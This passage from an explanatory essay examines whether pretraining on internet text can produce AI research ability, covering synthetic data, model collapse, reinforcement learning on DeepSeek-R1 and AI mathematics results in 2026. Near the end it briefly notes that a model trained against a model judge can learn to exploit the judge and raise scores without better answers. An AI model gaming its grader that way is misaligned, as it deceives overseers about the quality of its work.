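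About half of the recent progress in these models came without any fall in loss, and the rest seems to have come with lower loss. This doesn't prove that lower loss caused the rest, because a developer who can afford a better base model can usually afford better post-training too. Ivanov also isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading closed models.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with either extreme view. Loss still helps to predict the scores, which it would not do if lower loss had stopped being useful. Scores also rise by 7 points a year among models with equal base-model loss. One would not expect that if post-training only drew out what pretraining had put in, unless developers are also getting much better at drawing it out.

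In principle, a model could have infinite loss and still be arbitrarily capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to tokens that occur in the text.

### From predicting code to doing research

OpenAI's series is the best public evidence that pretraining is still improving at a leading laboratory. It is much weaker evidence that pretraining on internet text can produce research ability, partly because the test text is code. Code is unusually regular, and developers have been training models on more and more of it. A model trained on three times as much code will predict code better even if it has learned nothing new from the rest of the web.

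Ivanov's data suggest that the growing emphasis on code doesn't distort the picture much, at least among open-weight models. The study measured loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures were strongly correlated, although the correlations were weaker for some individual datasets, and the choice of measure made little difference to the main result.

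But web text isn't a record of expert thinking either. OpenAI's codebase presumably includes programs that run AI experiments, so predicting it may well take some knowledge of research. But it mostly contains the programs that the team decided to keep. A model could become very good at predicting those programs without learning why the team rejected other designs, which is the gap that premise 1 describes.

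The test text may also have become easier for newer models for reasons that have little to do with general ability. If OpenAI's engineers wrote some of the code with help from earlier models, it will resemble other machine-written code. Later base models were trained on a great deal of such code from the web, while GPT-3.5 was trained on almost none. Researchers could check whether this matters by dating each file in the test set and comparing the losses on older and newer files.

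The loss also doesn't show what the models trained on. A developer can lower it with more web text, a larger model, better algorithms or synthetic data. The first three are compatible with "internet text alone", but the fourth may not be. OpenAI has not published a breakdown, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 came from web text. If the fall depended heavily on synthetic data, it would even be consistent with the plateau argument, which concerns only what people have already written.

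Another difficulty is that the mathematics Pachocki associates with a loss of 0.76 didn't come from a base model alone. An internal model produced the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* doesn't give that model's loss, but Pachocki probably meant that model or a closely related one. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Such long reasoning doesn't lower perplexity, as Pachocki notes, so the loss series doesn't measure an ability that the results depended on.

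Pachocki can reply that the improvement in the base model made the difference. OpenAI was already training its models to reason in 2024 and 2025, but groundbreaking results came only after the loss fell below 0.8. This is a reasonable argument for the main-source reading of "alone", which requires only that pretraining supply most of the ability. However, OpenAI also kept improving its reinforcement learning over the same period. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could give GPT-4's base model the same post-training as the model with a loss of 0.76 and test both on the same open problems.

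## Synthetic text that supplies the missing reasoning

The plateau argument concerns only text that people have already published, but a developer can have a model or paid experts write what is missing. There are four main methods:

- Rephrasing: a model rewrites web pages in a more useful form, such as a tutorial or a worked problem.
- Corpus expansion: a model turns a few documents into many that discuss the same facts from different angles.
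- Thought inference: a model guesses the reasoning behind a text and adds it.
- Paid expert traces: specialists record the steps of their work as they do it.

### Rephrasing pages and expanding a small corpus

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of rephrasing pretraining text, using more than a trillion generated tokens. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters, was trained on 21 billion tokens, and was scored by its average on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on the original pages scored 11.8. Replacing half of the training text with versions in the style of Wikipedia raised the score to 13.1, and replacing half with maths problems and worked solutions raised it to 15.3. The best existing web corpus gave 13.8.

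A generator with one billion parameters wrote maths problems that were slightly more useful than those written by one with 27 billion. The larger generator surely knows more, so rephrasing seems to help mainly by putting information in a better form rather than by adding knowledge.

Corpus expansion is for facts that appear in too few documents for a model to learn them well. The Stanford thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) describes EntiGraph, a method that lists the people, places and ideas in a document and has a model write about how they relate. Thirty such items form 435 pairs, so one article can yield hundreds of different discussions. EntiGraph turned roughly a million tokens of articles into 455 million. As the synthetic text grew, a model trained on it kept getting better at answering questions about the articles from memory. Training on the articles themselves,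 or on paraphrases of them, improved its answers slowly or not at all.

This could help a model absorb a small specialist literature, but it doesn't teach what authors left out of their articles. Yang also warns that the generator might invent more connections if the source were a complex research paper.

### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

Thought inference is meant to fill in what a text leaves out. Ruan and colleagues split web documents about mathematics into passages of about eight sentences. They gave GPT-4o-mini each passage along with the three before it, and asked it for the missing background knowledge and the reasoning behind each claim.

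Suppose a proof contains this line:

> For every integer *n*, *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6.

The model might write the following thought and place it before the line:

> *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), which is a product of three consecutive integers. One of them is a multiple of 3, and at least one is even. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, 6 divides the product.

Without the thought, a model in training has to memorise the "6" or work it out in a single prediction. The thought breaks the work into steps that each follow fairly easily from the one before. If the probability of "6" rises from 10% to 90%, the loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 0.11. The model also trains on a factoring trick that works on other problems.

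Special markers separate the thoughts from the original text. In training, a thought comes before its passage half the time, which teaches the model to reason before it writes. Otherwise the thought comes after, which teaches the model to infer the reasoning behind finished text.

Ruan and colleagues tested this on a 1.1-billion-parameter model that had already had general pretraining. They trained each version on about 8 billion more tokens, and all but one version started from the same 480 million tokens of web text. MATH consists of competition problems and GSM8K of school word problems.

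| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion different tokens of original text | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Rephrased text | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Rephrased text with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

With inferred thoughts, the model did better than one that saw 17 times as much original text. But GPT-4o-mini, a far stronger model than the one in training, wrote both the thoughts and the rephrased text with reasoning. The rephrased text achieved about 70% of the improvement on MATH, so much of the benefit came from copying GPT-4o-mini's reasoning. Attaching each thought to the passage it explains helped further. Mixing the same thoughts with unrelated passages lowered the MATH score to 22.4%.

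#### How a model selects its own thoughts

To do without the stronger model, Ruan and colleagues had the small model write four candidate thoughts $Z$ for each passage $X$ and gave each one a weight:

$$w = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}$$

Here $p(Z)$ is how likely the thought is before seeing the passage, $p(X \mid Z)$ is how likely the passage is given the thought, and $q(Z \mid X)$ is how likely the model is to write that thought after seeing the passage. The program then picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

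Suppose the factoring thought has values of 0.002, 0.5 and 0.01, which give a weight of 0.1. A vague thought, such as "this is a fact about whole numbers", might have 0.01 for all three values, which gives a weight of 0.01. (Real probabilities are far smaller.) If these were the only two candidates, the program would choose the factoring thought 91% of the time. A thought that copied the line would predict it perfectly, but would be as hard to predict as the line itself.

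The model then trains on the chosen thoughts and writes new ones. Its MATH scores rose for three rounds, and it beat models trained with the same amount of computation on repeats of the original text. Choosing among more candidates also helped, up to eight, the most the researchers tried. In a separate experiment, thoughts from the latest version of the model were more useful than those from earlier versions, so the thoughts themselves seem to have improved.

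GPT-4o-mini still supplied about 550 million tokens of thoughts to start the process. That is a small amount for pretraining, but a person reading full-time would need more than a decade to finish it. The experiments also used mostly mathematical text, and GSM8K scores fell over successive rounds unless the researchers fine-tuned the model on similar problems.

### A reader's thoughts instead of the author's

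Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*. They asked a model to simulate an expert's thoughts while analysing a document, then added those thoughts to the end of it. The thoughts are a reader's, so they don't need to match what the author was thinking.

Wang and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one of them on documents with added thoughts. That model trained on about a third as many documents as the other, but it averaged 43.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 26.2%. Llama 3.1, a model of the same size trained on 150 times as many tokens, scored 46.8%. The researchers estimate that adding thoughts cuts the training tokens needed for a given level of performance to a third.

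Part of the gain may come from practice at writing out solutions, which helps on most of these benchmarks. The thoughts also came from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so some of the skill came indirectly from reinforcement learning, and the method is hard to count as pretraining on internet text alone. Still, a generator with 1.5 billion parameters mostly gave better results than one with 7 billion, so the benefit doesn't depend simply on how much knowledge the generator contains.

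Thoughts about documents written for experts were shorter than those about documents for undergraduates. Wang and colleagues suggest that expert documents may use more specialised concepts without needing more steps of reasoning. Another possible explanation is that a small model has less to add to text that is too difficult for it, which would be a serious limitation for learning to do research.

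Thoughts can also be placed inside the document. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a mid-training method in which a teacher model inserts thoughts at suitable points without changing the original words.

### A model that writes its own documents

Yang's thesis also tests whether a model can improve its pretraining without a stronger model to learn from. The method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, begins by finding pairs of related documents in the corpus, such as a paper and a program that implements its idea. The model learns to write one document in each pair given the other. It then writes new documents, each based on one drawn at random from the corpus. A fresh model trains on both the original and the new text.

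One original document was a forum post reviewing coffee houses in San Diego. The model used it to write an essay about espresso machines and a promotional piece comparing San Diego's coffee with New York's.

The baseline model was trained on the same original text 20 times. A comparison model was trained with the same computing budget but on far more fresh text. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks.

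| Model and training tokens | Repeated text | Synthetic documents added | More fresh text | Share of fresh text's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 42% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% | 48% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.3% | 59.6% | 60.6% | 58% |

The gains in the larger runs are only about a point, even though the shares in the last column look large. The baseline is also easier to beat because it was trained on the same text 20 times, well past the point where repetition stops being efficient. On held-out web text, the synthetic documents improved the largest model's perplexity only 29% as much as fresh text did.

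An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents in the smallest run and 6.5% in the largest, compared with 1.8% of the real documents. A model trained on the synthetic documents still did better, perhaps because scattered errors partly average out.

Yang explains the gain by noting that ordinary pretraining treats each document separately. To write a document related to another, a model has to work out what the two have in common. That connection was already in the corpus, but the model had not learned it. A better architecture might learn it without synthetic text.

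### How much synthetic text to use

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. With larger amounts of training text, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks written entirely by a model was worse.

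They estimate that the best share of rephrased text is about 30%. This figure is rough because they tried 20% and 50% but nothing in between, even in their most fine-grained search. Niklaus and colleagues found the best results with 60% to 80% synthetic text.

The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured loss on held-out text mostly written by people. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which resemble the questions and answers in their synthetic text. Rephrasing pages as tables, for example, greatly improved reading-comprehension scores but lowered scores on a test of common sense. A developer who chose the mixture by benchmark scores could get a model that does well on tests but has lost some of the variety of human writing.

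Variety in synthetic text matters even when it comes with mistakes. In a sample of maths problems written by Qwen 3, every output had a separate problem and solution, but in a larger sample 76% of outputs opened with the same word. SmolLM2 often left its solutions incomplete, but its writing varied much more, and models learned more from it. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which describes rephrasing for training runs of trillions of tokens, also stresses diversity and concludes that synthetic data has "no silver bullet".

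### Model collapse

The main objection to synthetic text is that errors and omissions may build up when models learn from other models' output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this danger widely known. Each generation of models loses some information about the original data, especially about rare material.

Suppose one document in a corpus of 1,000 contains an unusual idea. A model learns the corpus perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, which replace the old ones. The chance that none of them contains the idea is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the idea has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations, and later generations can't recover it once it is gone.

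The idea can't disappear from the corpus if the developer keeps the original documents. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared discarding old text with keeping it, using small language models and a collection of children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous generation's, the loss rose steadily, and by the eighth round one model was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When new stories were added to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell.

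They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If synthetic data replace the original, every round adds the same amount of error, so after $n$ rounds the error is $n$ times the first round's. If the data accumulate, the error is at most proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the first round's under replacement but no more than 1.55 times under accumulation.

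Keeping the original data doesn't remove every problem. In an experiment with images of faces, the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can still be worse than one trained only on real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) therefore uses a stricter definition, under which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data, even if its loss stays level.

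In the most recent experiments, the share of synthetic text mattered most. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, found that drawing synthetic text from several models helped slightly when all the training text was synthetic, but not when half of it was real. This evidence suggests that older crawls are worth preserving as AI text spreads across the web, but it doesn't imply that deliberate rephrasing will fail. Kang and colleagues found signs of model collapse with synthetic textbooks. They found none with rephrased text, although they tested it for only a single generation.

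### Plausible thoughts and real ones

Whoever wrote the line about $n^3 - n$ may never have thought of factoring it. They could have used induction, because going from $n$ to $n+1$ adds $3n(n+1)$, which is always a multiple of 6. Or they could have computed 6, 24, 60 and 120, noticed the pattern, and looked for a proof afterwards. The sentence would be the same in all three cases.

Ruan and colleagues' method gives the most weight to whatever reasoning best predicts the published text, so the weights can't be used to identify the reasoning the author actually followed. The researchers describe GPT-4o-mini's thoughts as a "proxy for human ground-truth thoughts", but they judged the thoughts by how well models trained on them performed. This is good enough for learning to prove things, because a student who reconstructs a valid proof has learned something useful even if the author found it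 another way.

Correctness may not matter much for teaching a style of reasoning. Yang describes a set of 1,000 worked solutions, about half of which had wrong answers. Training an existing model on them raised its score on a mathematics competition from 26.7% to 50.0%.

The difference matters more for learning to choose what to try. Suppose researchers try a technique on 100 problems, it works on 20, and they publish only those. A model that infers the reasoning behind the 20 papers will generate 20 convincing accounts of why the technique was a good choice. A second model trained on these accounts would learn that the technique nearly always works, when the true rate is 20%. The first model has the published result before it generates the reasoning, so the reasoning tends to lead to that result.

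A generator can add false starts, and reasoning models often do. Training on these could teach a model to notice and correct its own mistakes, but they would reflect the mistakes models make rather than the ones chemists usually make. One good test would be to have a model infer the thoughts behind papers whose authors kept detailed notebooks, then check how often it identifies the alternatives they rejected.

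### What is new in text a model writes for itself

Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $D$ the original corpus, and $S$ the text written by a model that has learned only from $D$. A basic result in information theory, the data processing inequality, states that

$$I(W;S) \leq I(W;D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. If nothing in the corpus indicates which temperatures a chemist tried first, no amount of synthetic text can reveal them.

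The model can add the results of computation. The statement that 8633 is 89 times 97 contains no information beyond the number 8633, but it saves the next reader from factoring it. Inferred thoughts similarly save a later model from working out every omitted step in one prediction. A corpus may support many conclusions that no model has yet had enough computation to reach, so this kind of self-improvement could produce large gains, especially in mathematics.

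New facts about the world have to come from outside the corpus, for instance from a stronger model, a laboratory or a person who remembers what happened.

### Paying experts to record their work

Of the four methods, only paid expert traces can add facts and judgements that nobody has written down. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI, in an effort called Project Mercury, hired people who used to work in investment banking and paid them to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Scale AI, which supplies training data, has moved from crowdsourced work towards demonstrations by people with professional credentials. Forethought suggests that automating AI research may require similar data, perhaps including recordings of researchers' screens.

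Such recordings would contain far more detail than papers. Someone who talks for a quarter of the working day at 150 words a minute produces about 3,000 tokens per hour, compared with the five per hour estimated earlier for a published paper. A thousand scientists would produce about 6 billion tokens in a year, which is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus but somewhat larger than DeepSeek's set of worked post-training examples.

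Experts would still leave out whatever they can't put into words or don't notice themselves doing. A screen recording would catch some of this, since it shows which result a researcher looked at before changing the plan, but it would miss a researcher greasing a thread in a laboratory. Talking aloud may also change how people work, and a year is short for research projects whose early decisions prove useful only much later.

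These are reasons for a developer to collect the recordings carefully, and perhaps to fill the remaining gaps with inferred thoughts. Paid traces complicate the plateau argument because they could supply much of what premise 1 describes as missing, and a model could learn from them by ordinary next-token prediction, but they are not internet text.

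## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

With synthetic text, a model or a paid expert has to write the missing reasoning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires only problems and a program that checks the answers, because the model being trained finds its own reasoning by trial and error.

### Sixteen attempts at one problem

Suppose the problem is to find how many positive whole numbers divide 360. The developer knows that the answer is 24 but has no worked solution. The procedure in *DeepSeek-R1*, called group relative policy optimisation, would go as follows:

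1. The model writes 16 separate attempts, each with some reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program compares each answer with 24 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group.
4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the better attempts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the worse ones.

The third step uses the formula

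$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ sets the direction and strength of the change. If four attempts are right, each of them gets an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. Two safeguards stop the model from changing too fast. One limits how much a single batch can shift the probabilities, and the other penalises the model for drifting far from an earlier version of itself.

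Some of the correct attempts may have listed the divisors one by one. Others may have written 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5 and multiplied 4 × 3 × 2, since a divisor can contain up to three 2s, two 3s and one 5. The second method is more reliable for large numbers, so over many such problems it gets more reward and the model uses it more often. Nobody has to write the method down or tell the model that it is better. But the check is crude, and an attempt that reaches 24 through two mistakes that cancel out gets full credit.

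This procedure needs no record of expert thought, but the model must already succeed sometimes. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16. For a model that succeeds once in a million tries, the chance is 0.0016%. Pretraining makes the first successes possible, because a network with random weights would write gibberish and practically never produce a solution.

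### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In early 2025 DeepSeek reported applying this procedure directly to a base model. The resulting model, R1-Zero, received no worked examples after pretraining. Its prompt instructed it to reason before answering but didn't specify how. The program rewarded only correct answers and a correct layout, with the reasoning and the answer inside separate markers.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. The model's average score with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for human competitors.

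The training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. R1-Zero's answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. The program didn't reward length or self-checking, so these habits presumably became more common because they led to more right answers.

R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can learn to reason well without being shown examples of reasoning after pretraining. It is weaker evidence about what the base model had already learned from the web, which included worked mathematics and answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this material enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select and improve.

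DeepSeek also fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of long reasoning. Before any reinforcement learning of its own, this version scored 59.0% on the same competition, a gain 70% as large as R1-Zero's. The result still depended on earlier reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek produced the examples with help from R1-Zero, which had developed its reasoning over millions of attempts.

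### Whether the base model could already do it

If R1-Zero's base model could already solve most of these problems occasionally, training may have only made it more reliable. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. When a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them are right, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

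The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If two of ten attempts are right, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%. Researchers average pass@$k$ over all the problems in a test.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues made this comparison across several model families and training algorithms, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. The trained models' reasoning was within the range of what the base models already generated. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what such training can achieve.

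Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average score while making it less likely to solve some problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the easy one in 30% of its attempts and the hard one in 2%, for an average of 16%. Training raises success on the easy problem to 95% by favouring a method that rarely works on the hard one, where success falls to 0.1%. The average for one attempt rises to 48%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving the hard one.

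A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. But base models also caught up on programming problems, where a guess is much less likely to pass the tests.

Yue and colleagues did find that distillation, a kind of post-training in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, expanded what the weaker model could do. So not all post-training is elicitation, although the stronger model may have got its ability from its own pretraining.

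### Longer training and harder practice

A team at Nvidia replied with ProRL (2025), which trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. The model learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that it had failed in every attempt before this training. On several mathematics tests, though, its score at large $k$ stayed the same or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so ProRL did not start from a pure base model.

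Practice can take a model beyond its initial abilities because success on easy problems improves its chances on harder ones. Suppose a problem requires three skills, and the model applies each correctly 10% of the time. It solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, so about 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success for it to learn from. If practice on easier problems raises each skill to 80%, the model will solve the hard problem about half the time and can then learn from practising it too.

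*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned progression of practice problems, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. This would fit the finding in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that reinforcement learning adds ability when practice problems are at the edge of what the model can do.

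Whether the model in the three-skill example gained a new ability depends partly on how we define one, since it had every skill at the start but could rarely combine them. The definition matters less as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time would complete a 100-step task about three times in 10<sup>16</sup> attempts, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed in 37% of attempts. Even if we say the first model already had the ability, no realistic amount of sampling would reveal it. Research projects have far more than 100 steps, although researchers can recover from many of their mistakes.

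### Better sampling instead of training

The best evidence for the other side is Karan and Du's procedure, which has a base model rewrite its own drafts and nearly matches reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. In effect, it draws a whole answer $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)^{\alpha}$, where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability for that answer and $\alpha > 1$.

This is different from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose an answer to the divisor problem can begin with "List" or "Factorise". The model gives "List" a probability of 60%, split equally among six answers, and "Factorise" 40%, all on one answer. At a low temperature, the model begins with "List" because it is the more likely first word. If $\alpha$ is 4, the whole-answer method chooses the "Factorise" answer 98% of the time.

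Reinforcement learning also concentrates probability on a few kinds of answer, but it uses a checker to decide which ones. Karan and Du's method needs no checker and kept more of the base model's variety. So at least some of the improvement people credit to reinforcement learning was already available from the base model's probabilities.

But the sampling method works only when a model's most probable answers tend to be right. Karan and Du also compared it with a fairly small training run. Their result doesn't show that sampling could match R1-Zero, which learned to write long answers with many checks and changes of approach. Its base model probably rarely wrote such answers.

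### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI and Anthropic have trained far larger models than those in most of these experiments. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with o3 is one of several in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the two companies' loss values are not comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
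| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before 2026, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at that rate. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. The biggest jump among the Claude models came with 3.7 Sonnet, the first that could reason at length before answering.

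These losses are for the base models, so the near-equal values mean that GPT-4o and o3 started from about equally good text predictors, which may or may not have been the same model.

A good deal else differed between the two:

- Reinforcement learning: OpenAI trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.
- Scale: OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* says that the company increased both training compute and reasoning time by a further factor of ten.
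- Other training data: AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* guesses that OpenAI combined reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems with fine-tuning on high-quality data.
- Tools: OpenAI also trained o3 to use tools, such as running code, while it reasons.

Lorica credits much of the 22-point gain to reinforcement learning, which is probably right, but some of the gain comes from letting the model write more before it answers. The two effects are hard to separate, because a model that has never practised long reasoning may not make good use of the extra space. R1-Zero learned to write longer answers during reinforcement learning, and its score rose at the same time.

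The comparison also doesn't settle whether the ability was latent. Raschka holds that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it, which is close to Pachocki's view that other methods mostly harness what pretraining produces. If so, GPT-4o's base model could already do much of what o3 does. But the numbers are equally compatible with o3 having learned something new. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing pass@k for the base models, with enough attempts to see whether they catch up.

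The figures show that pretraining loss does not determine a model's ability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan regards loss as a rough lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. Pretraining is still important. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so a better base model can partly replace the long reasoning that reinforcement learning teaches.

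### How much information the rewards contain

A defender of pretraining might point out that a checker gives the model little information. Each check gives at most one bit, right or wrong, so R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, not counting the practice problems themselves. By that measure, reinforcement learning is fairly light tuning, and nearly all the ability seems to have come from pretraining.

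A small amount of outside information can go with a large new ability, so we can't infer from R1-Zero's 660 kilobytes how much of its skill was latent. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began in 2017 with random moves and, after about 4.9 million games against itself, beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Each game's result also gave it at most one bit of information. Its initial random network didn't know how to play Go, so the skill came from a huge amount of computation, guided by the rules and the game results.

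### What this means for "pretraining alone"

The evidence so far suggests that on short problems of a familiar kind, reinforcement learning mostly draws out ability the base model already has, since base models often do as well when given enough attempts. It seems able to create new ability when training is long and the practice problems get gradually harder. Most experiments supporting either claim used small models, so the results could differ for the largest developers' models.

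Under the prompting-only reading, Karan and Du's sampler counts as "pretraining alone" because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, while R1-Zero doesn't because its training changed them. If much of what reasoning models do was already latent in the pretrained models, the critics have been judging pretraining by scores that were far too low.

If the light-tuning reading is right, a few thousand examples could bring out most of R1-Zero's improvement once those examples existed. Human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so a developer who had only those solutions would have had to find reasoning that includes these steps some other way.

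The dispute matters most for the main-source reading. If the ability was latent in the pretrained model, pretraining supplied most of it and this reading is roughly correct for mathematics and code. If reinforcement learning created the ability, the critics are right that pretraining falls short but wrong that progress must stop there, because a checker can reward reasoning that nobody has published. The boundary between pretraining and reinforcement learning may also become harder to draw. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a limit on pretraining could lead developers to move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage.

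Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) go further in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, where they find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. This is their judgement, unsupported by any experiment. If they are right, a plateau in pretraining would do little to limit what AI can achieve, and much of the argument about internet text would matter only for deciding which stage of training deserves the credit.

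Reinforcement learning is also limited by how well the model's answers can be checked. DeepSeek avoided using another model to judge R1-Zero's answers because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. It later used such judges to train R1 on general requests that no simple program could grade, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them risked teaching R1 to raise its scores from the judge without giving better answers. Many research tasks have no automatic check, and Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

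## Research ability in 2026 and the step beyond human experts

Research involves choosing a problem, finding a method, carrying it out and judging the result. By late 2026, AI systems could find and carry out methods well enough to settle mathematical problems that had been open for decades. There is much less evidence that they can choose good problems or judge research well.

### Choosing the problem

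People chose the problems behind the best-known results of 2026. On 24 November, OpenAI released answers to both problems that Kalai had set for Polymath projects in 2010 and 2015 (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). For its October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published papers on 372 of them (9%), according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

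Mathematicians had already stated these problems precisely and agreed that the answers would matter, which is a large part of choosing a problem well. Choosing also matters less when attempts are cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result costs very roughly $100 to $1,000, so a developer can try thousands of problems and ignore the failures, while a mathematician who spends years on each one has to choose carefully. But trying so many problems only works if somebody can easily tell which attempts succeeded.

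It is hard even to measure how well a model chooses questions, because people disagree about how to score them. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, had two human raters and five models label the outcomes of 90 items after reading only abstracts. It measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two human raters had a kappa of only 0.17, although one of them was not an expert. Two leading models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of the 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60. Without reliable labels, nobody can tell whether the models were better at the task or similar training gave them similar biases.

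### Finding a method and carrying it out

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had looked for a way to find one without random choices in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. The best method had an extra factor in its number of steps, which is no more than about 4 for any network that could exist. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that removes this factor.

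Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers on who did what. They say the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson adds that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent roughly two years on the problem.

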